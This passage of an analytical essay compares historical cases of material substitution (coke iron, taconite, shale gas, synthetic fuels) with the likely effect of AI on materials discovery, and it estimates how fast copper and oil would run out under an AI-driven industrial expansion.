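The old furnace's construction cost doesn't count in the comparison, because the owner had already spent that money. A new process therefore has to be much better before it replaces equipment that still works.

In *The choice of fuel in the eighteenth-century iron industry*, King (2011) re-examined the Coalbrookdale accounts. He confirmed Hyde's costs for pig iron but not for bar iron, because the company's forge was small and inefficient. He concluded that forges had overcome any technical difficulty with coke iron before 1728. Cheap Russian iron then caused a slump in the 1730s. The Swedes raised their prices from 1747, and in 1754 new Shropshire furnaces began making coke iron for forges.

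Abiah Darby, the widow of Darby's son, remembered it differently. In a 1775 letter quoted in *Coke smelting* (Allen 2014), she dated the idea of making bar iron from coke pig iron to about 1749 and credited it to her husband, who she said had refused to patent it. If she was right, engineering problems held coke back for twenty years longer than King thinks. King relies on the company's accounts, which are better evidence than her memory, though they come from a single firm.

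From 1750 to 1770 ironmasters built 27 coke furnaces and closed 25 charcoal ones. A contemporary survey listed charcoal furnaces that had closed "owing either to want of wood or the introduction of making coak iron", which shows that people at the time also found the two causes hard to separate. Iron smelted with coke probably passed half of British pig iron output in the 1770s, some 130 years after charcoal prices began to rise faster than other prices. By the 1800s Britain was making 253,000 tonnes of pig iron a year with a fuel that did not depend on woodland.

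### Taconite after Minnesota's rich ore

The Mesabi Range in Minnesota supplied most of America's iron ore in the first half of the twentieth century. The best ore was more than half iron and soft enough for shovels to load straight into railway wagons. Much more of the range consisted of taconite, an extremely hard rock with only 25–30% iron, scattered in fine grains.

Edward Davis of the University of Minnesota began working on taconite in the 1910s. He ground the rock to powder and pulled out the magnetic grains with magnets. He then had to form the powder into lumps, because the blast in a furnace would blow loose powder out of the top. A company opened a plant at Babbitt in 1922 but closed it in 1924 because it couldn't compete with rich ore.

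Steelmakers mined so much rich ore during the Second World War that they began to plan for it to run out, so the early 1940s are the best date for the scarcity signal. Davis had already been working on taconite for more than twenty years, but the first large plant, at Silver Bay on Lake Superior, did not open until 1955. Taconite did not make up half of the ore shipped from Minnesota until around 1970.

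Engineering problems caused part of the delay. Ordinary drills wore out quickly on taconite, and Davis's group had to learn to roll the damp powder into marble-sized pellets and bake them hard enough to survive transport by ship. But much of the delay was financial, because the new plants cost hundreds of millions of dollars and had to compete with rich ore from new mines in Labrador and Venezuela.

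Taxes also mattered. Minnesota taxed ore in the ground every year, which would have ruined a company that owned enough taconite for decades of mining. In 1941 the state switched to taxing the tons produced. In 1964 voters approved a constitutional amendment that protected taconite companies from unequal tax increases for 25 years, and several more plants followed.

By then steelmakers had another reason to buy pellets, because trials around 1960 had shown that a blast furnace made much more iron from uniform pellets than from natural ore. The search for a way to use poor rock had produced a better material than the one it replaced, which nobody could have counted on in 1942.

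### Shale gas

American pipelines began cutting deliveries of natural gas in the early 1970s, and in the cold winter of 1976–77 schools and factories closed for lack of it. The main cause was a price cap. Since 1954 federal regulators had held down the price of gas sold across state lines, so producers had little reason to look for more.

Shale holds a lot of gas, but in pores so small and poorly connected that very little flows into a well. Drillers had taken modest amounts from shallow shale since 1821. Since the late 1940s, oil companies had used hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock by pumping fluid into a well at high pressure. After the shortage, the government paid for research on shale, and in 1980 Congress introduced a tax credit for gas that was hard to extract.

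George Mitchell, a Texas gas producer, drilled his first well into the Barnett, a deep shale near Fort Worth, in 1981. His engineers could get gas out, but the thick gel they pumped in to crack the rock cost too much. In 1997 and 1998 one of them, Nick Steinsberger, tried a fluid that was almost entirely water, with a little lubricant. It was far cheaper and worked at least as well. Devon Energy bought the company in 2002 and combined the method with horizontal drilling, which lets a well run through the shale for a kilometre or more. Shale supplied about 2% of American gas in 2000 and half by about 2014.

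The science of the 1970s did not rule out the cheap fluid. Engineers found it by trying many combinations in a particular rock, and for most of that time almost nobody else was trying. Congress began to lift the price cap in 1978, and so much ordinary gas came onto the market that the price fell in the mid-1980s. It stayed near $2 per thousand cubic feet until the end of the 1990s. Mitchell could persist because he had the tax credit and a contract to supply a pipeline at above-market prices.

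The price more than tripled between 1999 and 2005, and dozens of companies then copied what Mitchell and Devon had done. Shale gas reached half of the market more than forty years after the first cuts in deliveries and about fifteen years after the second price rise. At the start of those fifteen years, the method had just taken seventeen years to develop.

### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

The oil embargo of 1973 and the Iranian revolution of 1979 led Congress to try to replace imported oil with fuel from coal and oil shale, a rock that releases oil when heated. In June 1980 it created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, with about $20 billion in initial funding. The targets were 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992, roughly an eighth of American oil use.

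The technology for making petrol from coal already existed. German companies had used it on a large scale during the Second World War, and the American government had run demonstration plants, with help from German engineers, until 1953. But the plants were enormous, and the estimated cost of building them rose along with the price of oil. In May 1982 Exxon abandoned an oil shale project in Colorado after its estimated cost passed $5 billion, and more than 2,000 people lost their jobs.

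Imported oil fell from about $37 a barrel in 1981 to about $14 in 1986. Congress took away most of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's money in December 1985, and it closed the following April. A few plants outlasted it. One in North Dakota, which had a separate federal loan guarantee, began turning coal into gas in 1984. Its owners defaulted the next year, but the plant kept running under new ones. Union Oil's shale plant in Colorado had a guaranteed price for its oil but took years to work properly, and it closed in 1991.

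South Africa faced similar costs but made a different decision. Its state-backed company Sasol had made petrol from coal since 1955, and it opened two much larger plants in the early 1980s, when many countries refused to sell the government oil. The decision differed because the South African government expected its oil supply to remain insecure whatever happened to the price, not because Sasol had a scientific discovery that the Americans lacked.

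| | Coke | Taconite | Shale gas | American synthetic fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity signal | 1640s (disputed) | early 1940s | early 1970s | 1973 |
| Demonstration | 1709 | 1910s | 1821, in shallow shale | 1913, in Germany |
| First plant | 1709 for castings, 1754 for forges | 1922 | early 1980s, in deep shale | 1984 |
| Displacement | probably 1770s | about 1970 | about 2014 | never |
| Signal to displacement | about 130 years | nearly 30 years | more than 40 years | – |
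| Main cause of delay | cheap imported iron | capital and tax | low gas price, then engineering | fall in the oil price |

In each case, buyers found more of the old material elsewhere. They bought Swedish iron, Venezuelan ore, ordinary gas from newly profitable wells, or oil from new fields such as those in the North Sea. This helped the buyers but took away the customers the substitute's developers were relying on. Simon would have counted all four shortages as solved, and he would have been right about the price. But a substitute has to compete with every other way out of a shortage, and it can lose even when the technology works.

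### How long do new technologies usually take?

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, timed thirteen technologies that were not chosen for their connection to a shortage, including power stations, lamps, batteries and consumer goods such as the car and the video recorder. They measured from the first laboratory test of a prototype, which corresponds closely to the demonstration date used here, to "widespread commercialisation", when the number in use reached 20% of its peak. Between these dates, they recorded the first commercial sale or, for power stations, the first commercial unit to supply the grid.

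| Technology and country | Invention | First on the market | Widespread | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television, worldwide | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Car, United States | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

The median was 32 years overall, 43 for the four electricity generation technologies, and 27 for the nine other products. Products that replaced something people already used took 27 years, while those that needed a new market took 35.5. Gross and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, and the groups compared here are even smaller.

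Their threshold for widespread use is also easier to reach than displacement. It is set relative to a technology's own peak rather than to its rivals, so solar power in Germany counts as widespread in 2009, when it supplied about 1% of the country's electricity. For products still growing, the peak is unknown, so the researchers used the latest figure instead, which can make the wait look too short. They counted LED lights as taking 24 years, although in 2016 LEDs were only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes and had not reached the threshold.

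Most importantly, the sample deliberately excludes technologies that failed, because successful products have better records. The 32-year median therefore covers only technologies that succeeded, and a failure like American synthetic fuel could not have been included.

Fouquet (2010), in *The Slow Search for Solutions*, found much longer periods in Britain's move from wood, water, wind and animals to fossil fuels between 1500 and 1920. Across heating, power, transport and lighting, the process from invention to dominance took more than a hundred years on average, and the spread of the new technology alone took nearly fifty. He attributes the changes mainly to cheaper or better services, not to the old fuel running out. New technologies usually survived their early years by finding a niche, a small group of customers willing to pay more for some special quality, while engineers brought down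 the cost. The market for Darby's pots was such a niche, and it kept coke smelting in business for forty years before there was demand for the iron from forges.

*Historical energy transitions*, a later study, found that the quickest transition in any one sector took thirty years. It also suggests that energy price shocks may have started some of these transitions. The long averages therefore combine periods of high prices, when people worked hard on a replacement, with long periods when they had little reason to.

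### Would a severe shortage be faster?

Some of the delay in these averages has nothing to do with how fast people can work. The car took 69 years partly because American families had to become rich enough to buy one, and because the market kept growing through the century, which raised the 20% threshold. Gas turbines that reuse their waste heat took 46 years to become common in Britain, but European rules restricted burning gas in power stations from 1975 to 1990. Once the restriction ended, they took only five more years.

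A severe shortage removes much of this waiting, since customers already want the product and governments are more willing to change the rules. It can also shorten the early development of a technology. Bento and Wilson (2016) studied the formative phase, the uncertain early years before a technology has an established market. They found that this phase was unusually short for nuclear power because of military demand in the Second World War. It was also shorter for technologies that could readily replace an existing one, as substitutes for scarce materials often can. Motorists, for example, can switch to synthetic tyres without new roads or habits.

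Benjamin Sovacool has collected examples of fast change in peacetime, including French nuclear power and better cooking stoves in rural China. Arnulf Grubler and his colleagues reply that such cases mostly involve technologies that had already matured elsewhere or that gave users an obvious benefit. Both sides can be right, as American synthetic rubber shows. It displaced natural rubber within two years of the blockade, but Germans had been making Buna S since 1929, so the whole process took fifteen years. That is still less than half the median in Gross's sample, even though the threshold was more demanding.

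Simply subtracting the idle years from the averages would not correct them, though, because the averages also leave out failures, which makes them too low. Pressure also has to last long enough for companies to finish building. Oil stayed expensive for about twelve years after 1973. That was several times as long as the American rubber programme took, but each of the thirteen technologies that Gross and his colleagues timed took longer.

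## Which stages took the time, and could AI shorten them?

The table lists the earlier cases from the quickest displacement to the slowest, with unfinished cases last. The figure in brackets is the number of years from the scarcity signal to displacement. Synthetic nitrogen appears twice because its figure depends heavily on whether one counts from Crookes's warning or from the British blockade. The table omits guano because farmers replaced it with nitrate that miners were already selling.

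| Case | Scarcity signal | Demonstration | First plant | Displacement | Head start | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian cotton in Britain | 1861 | long before | long before | 1862 (1) | complete | dirty fibre, unsuitable machines |
| Synthetic rubber, Germany | 1939 | 1929 | by 1938 | 1940 (1) | plants running | cheap natural rubber before the war |
| Synthetic rubber, United States | 1942 | 1929, in Germany | 1942 | 1944 (2) | German patents, small trials | building butadiene plants |
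| Ceramic magnets in car radios | 1978 | 1950s | 1950s | 1980 at the latest (2) | complete | almost none |
| Petrol from coal, Germany | 1939 | 1913 | 1927 | about 1943 (4) | plants running | engineering, then cheap oil |
| Synthetic nitrogen, Germany | 1914 | 1909 | 1913 | by 1918 (4 at most) | plant running | building capacity |
| Kerosene for lamps | about 1850 | 1854 at the latest | mid-1850s | 1860s (10–20) | gas makers already heated coal | no cheap source of oil until 1859 |
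| Neodymium magnets for cobalt ones | 1978 | 1983 | mid-1980s | probably 1990s (12–21) | earlier rare earth magnets | finding the compound, then adoption |
| Synthetic nitrogen, worldwide | 1898 | 1909 | 1913 | about 1930 (about 30) | known reactions, electric furnaces | research, then copying |
| Taconite | early 1940s | 1910s | 1922 | about 1970 (nearly 30) | 20 years of research | capital and tax |
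| Shale gas | early 1970s | 1821, in shallow shale | early 1980s, in deep shale | about 2014 (over 40) | hydraulic fracturing | low gas price, then engineering |
| Coke for charcoal | 1640s (disputed) | 1709 | 1709 for castings, 1754 for forges | probably 1770s (about 130) | little | cheap imported iron |
| Car motor magnets without heavy rare earths | 2010 | 2016 at the latest | 2016 | not by 2025 | ways to use less dysprosium | heat resistance, slow model changes |
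| American synthetic fuel | 1973 | 1913, in Germany | 1984 | never | German and American plants | fall in the oil price |
| Helium for cooling wafers | 2026 | none | none | none | recycling equipment | no good substitute gas |

In the first six rows, someone at home or abroad already had a plant or crop producing the substitute when the shortage began, and the substitute took over within about four years. Where nobody had demonstrated the substitute before the signal, displacement took at least ten years. Car motor magnets without heavy rare earths still had less than half of the market after fifteen years.

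Taconite, shale gas and American synthetic fuel are exceptions to this pattern. Engineers had demonstrated all three long before the shortage, but two took decades to displace the old material and the third never did, because buyers found the old material elsewhere or its price fell. Demonstrating a technology early seems to speed displacement only while the shortage lasts. Wars caused five of the six quickest displacements. The sixth was in car radios, where manufacturers only had to fit a bigger magnet of a kind already on sale.

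### Six stages

AI would shorten some of these delays much more than others. Replacing a material involves roughly six stages, although they overlap and people often have to go back a step.

| Stage | Example | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the idea | Haber worked out what pressure and temperature might make ammonia worth producing | more thinking |
| Laboratory search | Mittasch's team tested 2,500 mixtures to replace osmium | more experiments, or better-chosen ones |
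| Pilot plant | Bosch's reactors failed until he gave them two walls | experiments on large equipment, with thinking in between |
| Testing for long-term failure | engine makers took three years to bring back alloys with little cobalt | mostly time, unless somebody can predict the result |
| Building plants | the United States built a synthetic rubber industry in about two years | more physical work |
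| Adoption by users | coke iron waited over forty years for the forges | a lasting price difference, and some redesign of products |

Thinking here includes calculating, reading and designing, which AI systems could do cheaply and in large amounts. But most stages mix thinking with physical work. Bosch had the idea for his reactor only after steel reactors had failed and he had examined the pieces. Construction also involves a good deal of desk work, such as the 600 engineering drawings for one butadiene plant.

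### What a partial speed-up is worth

If a share p of the work goes s times faster and the rest goes at its old pace, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1/((1−p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The part below the line is the fraction of the original time that remains.

BASF took about four years to get from Haber's demonstration to the plant at Oppau. If half of that time was research, research that went ten times faster would have cut the total to about 2.2 years (0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time). Infinitely fast research would only have cut it to 2 years. The next table gives the results for other shares and speeds.

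| Share of the work that goes faster | 6 times faster | 10 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 years | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 50% | 2.3 years | 2.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 90% | 1.0 year | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |

Unless nearly all of the work is research, the share matters far more than whether AI makes research six or ten times faster.

The one-half share for research is only an assumption. The reactor passed its trial after twenty of the fifty months, and assembly took the last twelve. Engineers were still working on the design in the eighteen months between, so research took between 40% and 76% of the time, depending on how much of that work counts as research. If research had been ten times faster, the project would have taken between 16 and 32 months instead of fifty.

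Both figures are probably too optimistic. The formula assumes the stages ran one after another, but BASF looked for a catalyst and developed the reactor at the same time. Mittasch's team first examined the iron catalyst in 1910, before Bosch had a reactor that lasted, so finding it sooner would probably not have opened Oppau earlier. Much of the research also consisted of building steel reactors and waiting for them to fail.

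The answer would be very different in other cases. After Pearl Harbor, nearly all the work on American synthetic rubber was construction, so p was small. Mitchell's engineers spent seventeen years on the Barnett shale before they tried a cheap fluid that worked. A better-directed search might have saved most of that time, though they would still have had to test each fluid in a real well.

### Predicted materials

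AI has so far helped most with finding candidates. In 2023 Google DeepMind used its GNoME model to predict that about 380,000 new crystals would be stable. But the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that the candidates were at once novel, credible and useful, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of automated research.

Microsoft's MatterGen, released in January 2025, generates crystals with properties the user specifies. To show that the method worked, its developers tried to make one predicted crystal, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, in the laboratory. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reanalysed their X-ray data and concluded that they had not made the predicted compound, but one very close to an oxide that chemists reported in 1971. That oxide was in MatterGen's training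 data.

The software missed this because the two metals share the same positions in the crystal at random, while the model assigns each position to one metal. The known oxide also resists compression slightly better than the sample the developers made. Juelsholt found no other clear case among the published predictions, apart from some iron oxides whose disorder the developers had acknowledged. The dispute is therefore about a single compound, but it is the only one the developers had made. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), another review, also treats the case as a sign that models of this kind still handle disorder badly.

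Most of what these models generate is less novel than it looks. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) compared the output of five models with known crystals. All but 1% of MatterGen's tetragonal and hexagonal crystals matched a known structure with different atoms in it. This matters less to a manufacturer short of dysprosium than to someone who wants a new kind of crystal, because a familiar structure that works with a cheaper metal would meet the manufacturer's need.

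### Automated laboratories

Somebody then has to make the material. Jelfs (2025), a chemist who designs organic materials by computer, describes synthesis as the bottleneck, whether the predictions come from AI or from older methods. The ingredients may be expensive or hard to obtain, the reaction may fail, or the product may be impossible to process into a useful form.

Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, built the A-Lab to tackle this problem. Its robots mix and heat powders, and its software interprets X-ray measurements of the product and chooses the next recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Other scientists questioned whether the X-ray data reliably identified the compounds and whether the compounds were new.

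In 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* that reduced the total to 36 compounds out of 57 targets. They removed one compound that was in the training data by mistake and four that X-rays alone could not confirm. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. By the corrected count, the laboratory still made about two target compounds a day, but only as small powder samples.

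*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a better estimate of s for laboratory search. It reviewed 42 studies of laboratories where an algorithm chooses the experiments. The reference method needed a median of 6 times as many experiments as the algorithm to get an equally good result. The algorithm's advantage tended to grow with the number of ingredients and settings to adjust, which suits a problem like Mittasch's.

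The reference method was usually random choice, though, and most of the comparisons replayed old data instead of running new experiments. A good chemist does better than random, so the advantage over an expert is probably smaller. But counting experiments leaves out the time robots save by working overnight. A sixfold reduction would have cut Mittasch's 6,500 tests to about 1,100.

AI may also help find recipes for making solid materials. That search can take weeks or years, according to Berkeley Lab's *New AI Modeling Approach Accelerates the Development of Advanced Materials*, which announced a model in August 2026 that predicts in minutes what forms as powders heat up, including the impurities. Earlier models accounted only for which reactions release energy, whereas this one also estimates how fast atoms move through the solid. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI model predicts how certain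 solid materials form in minutes* that the researchers tested the model on one material system against four earlier experiments, and that it doesn't provide a recipe a factory could use.

Companies make larger claims. The British firm CuspAI says it screened 300 trillion molecular structures for the Finnish chemicals company Kemira and delivered twenty candidates in six months, a process that had previously taken Kemira years. But the candidates still needed further testing, so most of the six stages lay ahead.

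### From a gram to a tonne

Spurgeon, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) say in *Born-Qualified* that researchers can now discover energy materials 10 to 100 times faster, but that the time from laboratory to market has not fallen in proportion. The formula predicts this if discovery was only a small part of the total time. Their admission is more convincing because many of them build automated laboratories.

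One reason they give is that laboratory equipment often has no industrial equivalent. A recipe that is cheap for a few milligrams can also be unaffordable at full scale, or use up a large part of the world's supply of some element, as Haber's osmium would have done. Their main example is the lithium-sulphur battery. Its key material can in theory store 5 to 10 times as much charge as the one in a lithium-ion battery, but the improvement in a practical battery is closer to twofold. Researchers mostly tested the battery in coin-sized cells for 50 to 200 charging cycles, but it loses capacity faster after about 100.

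Spurgeon and colleagues propose that automated laboratories should consider cost, durability and manufacturing from the start. This could help a lot, because AI might then reject hopeless candidates before anyone builds a pilot plant for them. It is still a proposal, and it depends on knowing in advance what goes wrong in factories, which companies often keep secret.

*Getting materials out of the lab* (Works in Progress, 2024) puts a laboratory's output of a material below a gram a day and a factory's above a tonne, more than a million times as much. Before buyers in demanding industries accept a material, they want to know how it deforms, burns and breaks, and start-ups often run out of money during these tests. Rolls-Royce tried carbon fibre in aircraft engines in 1968, found that it could not survive impacts, and went into receivership in 1971, partly because of the project. The first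 airliner made mostly of carbon fibre flew in 2009, about fifty years after the fibre was discovered.

AI might shorten some of these tests considerably. Battery makers measure how long a new cell lasts by charging and discharging it until it wears out. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained on public data from small cylindrical cells and tested on 123 large cells of eight types. The system used the first 50 cycles of about half the cells to estimate their physical condition and predict their lifetimes, then predicted the lifetimes of the rest from those results. The average error was 7.2%. The researchers estimate that testing the batch this way would take 33 days instead of 1,333.

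This is a roughly fortyfold speed-up in a stage that seems to depend on time alone, so it is the best evidence against the view that AI can help only with ideas. The study later appeared in *Nature*, but the battery company Farasis paid for it and supplied the cells and test data, according to the University of Michigan's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days data* (2026). All the cells were also lithium-ion, a type that wears out in ways older data can reveal, and a new substitute would have no such data. An average error of 7% may be good enough for choosing between battery designs, but probably not for approving a turbine blade.

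### Magnets without rare earths

Magnets are a good test, because manufacturers have had a strong reason to replace rare earths since 2010. The British company Materials Nexus used AI to design a magnet called MagNex, which contains no rare earths. *AI helps quickly develop rare earth-free permanent magnet* reports the company's claims that this took three months and that the materials cost a fifth as much as those in current rare earth magnets. The University of Sheffield's *Collaboration rapidly develops rare-earth-free materials* credits the company's software with screening well over 100 million compositions. Three months is very fast, but there is no sign yet of commercial production, and cheap materials are no help if the magnet is too weak or loses its magnetism when hot.

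Researchers had been looking for magnets without rare earths for more than 20 years, according to Ames Lab, an American national laboratory that has developed an AI tool for the search. *This New Scientific Breakthrough Could Lead To Magnets Without Any Rare Earth* (Bradley, 2026) describes the lab's work as still at the discovery stage.

Niron Magnetics, the company closest to large-scale production, makes magnets from iron nitride, a compound chemists have known about since the 1950s. It was founded in 2013 and opened a pilot plant in 2024. At that time it expected to open its first full-scale factory, with a capacity of 1,500 tons a year, in 2026. The date is now 2027, according to Investing News Network's *Niron Magnetics to Build US$1.8 Billion Alabama Plant* (2026). Construction of the company's Alabama plant should begin in 2028 and production in 2029.

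If Niron's first factory opens on time, it will open seventeen years after China restricted rare earth exports and fourteen years after the company was founded. Its planned output equals less than 1% of annual world production of neodymium magnets, by most estimates. Apparently no AI-designed substitute for a scarce material had reached commercial production by late 2026. But today's AI design tools are only a few years old, and even BASF needed four years after Haber's demonstration to begin commercial production.

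### Searching what people already know

AI might do more good by finding old ideas than by inventing new ones. The quickest displacements in the table all relied on a substitute that people already knew how to make, and people are not very good at finding these. When the price of cobalt rose, engineers "rediscovered" alloys that their own industry had used before. In 1942 Bernard Baruch's rubber committee criticised American officials for being slow to consider making butadiene from alcohol. An AI system that had read every patent, trade journal and plant record in Russian, German and English might have pointed out the alcohol route within days, and saving even a few months would have mattered.

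CuspAI has obtained exclusive rights to train AI on two large databases of crystal structures and on scientific journals from the publisher Wiley, according to Investing News Network's *AI Materials Foundry* (2026). The company aims to design new materials, but the same records would also help anyone searching for existing ones.

Published records limit what a search could find because they often leave out what a factory most needs to know, as BASF's rivals found with ammonia and Standard Oil found with synthetic rubber. A capable AI system might work out more of the missing steps than a human reader could, but it would have to check them by experiment. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that data are too scarce and synthesis too complex for AI to discover new materials without chemical insight. Databases also contain mistakes. Juelsholt found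 a tantalum-chromium oxide listed as experimentally confirmed with a structure it does not have at that composition.

Many old processes are also unused for a good reason. The oil industry knew how to make petrol from coal in 1980, but it cost too much, and reading more about the process would not have made it cheaper. A search would be most useful in cases like butadiene from alcohol, where the process was practical but the people in charge had not seriously considered it.

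### Would testing and construction still set the pace?

The slowest physical work arguably came after the chemistry was known. That was true of American synthetic rubber and of the older jet engine alloys that needed years of testing. The preprint review *Artificial Intelligence in Scalable Materials Synthesis and Manufacturing* (2025) likewise puts the main bottleneck between the laboratory and the factory.

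Building a plant can be quick once people know exactly what to build. American Cyanamid's plant at Niagara and BASF's at Leuna each took eleven months, and assembling the equipment at Oppau took twelve. Niron also plans to start production in Alabama about a year after starting construction. More of the delay comes before construction, while people choose a design, raise money and decide whether the shortage will last. AI could shorten the design work, but it could not convince investors that rare earths will still be expensive in 2035. A government can do that by guaranteeing a price.

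AI could also overlap the stages by running several pilot plants at once and designing the factory while the tests continue. BASF and the American rubber programme both did some of this, and both ended up with failed or surplus equipment as a result. The approach suits a government at war better than a company that has to make a profit, unless AI makes the failures much cheaper.

If AI cut the time needed before the first plant to almost nothing, new substitutes would start out much like those in the first six rows of the table, which displaced the old material in one to four years, mostly under wartime pressure. That would be much faster than the ten years or more that untested substitutes took, but still too slow to prevent a bottleneck in an economy that doubled every year, unless robots could also build the plants much faster than people did.

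## How much would scarcity slow an AI-directed expansion?

No AI-directed expansion has happened, so estimates of its speed are calculated from what today's factories need and produce. The most detailed estimate puts the doubling time at about a year. It includes poorer ore and dwindling oil, but mostly as extra costs. Scarcity can also cause delays, because a mine that opens in three years can't supply a factory that needs copper this year.

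### How fast machines could copy themselves

Forethought arrived at its figure of about a year in two rough ways. The first uses the value that American manufacturers produced in 2022, which was about half the value of their buildings and machines. This suggests that they could produce a second set in two years, which Forethought shortened to a year or less because automated factories could run all night and be better managed. The second uses a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months if the factories to make it already existed, and allowing for new factories raises the estimate to about a year. Forethought isn't very confident in these figures, and its appendix ends by putting the first doublings at "a few years".

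Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy), did the calculation industry by industry in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables that show what each of 398 industries buys from the others, how much equipment it needs and how fast that equipment wears out. He assumed that robots and AI do all the work, that production methods otherwise stay the same, and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. He then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together, known as the von Neumann growth rate.

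An economy with only one industry shows how this works. For each dollar of output, let a be the inputs it uses up, d the equipment it has to replace and k the equipment it needs to own. The growth rate is

g = (1 − a − d) ÷ k

If a is 50 cents and d is 10 cents, 40 cents of each dollar are left for new equipment. If k is 50 cents, that is enough to expand the equipment at a rate of 0.8 a year. Binder solved the same equation for all the industries at once:

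x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists each industry's output, and the tables A, D and K give the inputs, replacements and equipment that each industry needs from every other.

The result was a continuously compounded growth rate of 0.79 a year if plants ran around the clock, as in a wartime emergency. At that rate, output would double about every ten and a half months. Robots and data centres cost so little in this model that making labour free would raise the rate only to 0.85. Binder found broadly similar rates for other rich countries.

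In the fast-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1% of output today to 17%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Binder calculates that doubling the capital mining needs would lower the growth rate to 0.70, and that also allowing for the time it takes to install equipment and put up buildings would lower it to 0.59. If people also consumed part of the output, the rate might be 0.32, a doubling every 2.2 years.

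### Why oil matters more than copper

Binder tested scarcity by multiplying the machines and buildings that mines need per unit of output, since poorer deposits take more digging. The table converts his results into doubling times, which don't account for building delays or consumption. If mines need no extra machines or buildings, the doubling time is 0.9 years.

| Industry that needs more capital | Twice as much | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
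|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining | 0.9 years | 0.9 years | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.9 years | 0.9 years | 1.0 years | 1.1 years |
| Oil and gas | 0.9 years | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
| All mining, including oil and gas | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 4.2 years |

If all mining needed five times as much capital, the economy would grow at 0.50 a year instead of 0.79. Oil and gas account for about 70% of that slowdown, because they use far more capital than metal mining does. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc together account for less than 3%. Mining as a whole is only about 1% of output (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*), so even very expensive ore adds little to the cost of a machine.

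The table leaves out the extra energy needed to extract metal from poorer ore. In Chile's copper mines, the ore grade fell by 25% between 2003 and 2013, and energy use rose by 46%. In a model where energy is the main constraint, this omission probably makes metals look cheaper than they would be.

Oil also differs from metal because people burn most of it. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that roughly a third of the oil extracted so far went into making the buildings and machines that now exist. Doubling the stock of buildings and machines would take another 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel burned during the expansion. Multiplying it by five would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than the recoverable oil left. Gas would last much longer and coal longer still, but burning coal on that scale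 would be catastrophic for the climate.

The alternative is to electrify. At costs projected for 2030, Binder's economy would grow at 0.45 a year on solar power with batteries, or 0.50 on nuclear power. Both technologies are already on sale, which supports his view that fast growth requires no invention beyond the AI and the robots. However, he replaced every industry's fossil fuel purchases with electricity, which would include the natural gas that becomes fertiliser and the coal that turns ore into iron. Electric methods exist for both, but few plants use them.

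### How long would copper last?

Copper is the bulk metal that worries Binder most. Suppose people use an amount U of it this year, their use grows at a rate g, and a stock R remains in the ground. After T years they will have used U(e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g. The stock runs out when this equals R, so its lifetime is

T = ln(1 + gR ÷ U) ÷ g

Mines produce 23 million tonnes of copper a year, and reserves are 980 million tonnes, according to USGS (2026). Total resources, including reserves, are about 5 billion tonnes. Geologists have identified 1.5 billion tonnes of this and estimate that the other 3.5 billion remain undiscovered.

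| Growth rate of copper use, per year | Reserves last | All resources last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 years | 217 years |
| 0.03 | 27 years | 67 years |
| 0.32 | 8.4 years | 13.3 years |
| 0.59 | 5.5 years | 8.2 years |
| 0.79 | 4.5 years | 6.5 years |

If copper use grows at 0.59 a year, having five times as much copper would make it last less than three years longer. Finding twice as much as geologists expect would add just over a year, because use doubles in that time. Other materials would also run out quickly. Iron ore resources, which Binder considers ample at any plausible scale, would last about nine years.

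Even with these short lifetimes, the world would be using 26 times as much copper as now when the reserves ran out, and about 130 times as much when the resources ran out. Binder is therefore right that there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's. The lifetimes are short because a fast expansion reaches that size within a few years.

In the earlier cases, substitutes already in production took over within about four years, mostly in wartime, while those nobody had demonstrated took ten years or more. With growth of 0.59 a year, a substitute that took ten years would arrive after all the copper was gone. One already in production could arrive before the reserves ran out, but it would have to catch up with a growing market. After four years, demand for copper or its equivalent would be more than ten times today's, so supplying half the market would mean producing more than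 five times what the world uses today. No wartime substitute had to supply a market growing that fast, and American factories used less rubber in 1944 than in 1941.

The formula assumes that copper use grows at the same rate as output from the first day, with no recycling or substitution, and these assumptions could easily be wrong.

Growth would probably start more slowly. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after full automation and another two to double again, because today's economy makes too few machines. If copper use followed that path and then grew at 0.59 a year, reserves would last about nine years and all resources about twelve. That would be just enough time for an invention that takes ten years. But metal production would have to expand sooner than electricity, because building the machines and power stations takes metal.

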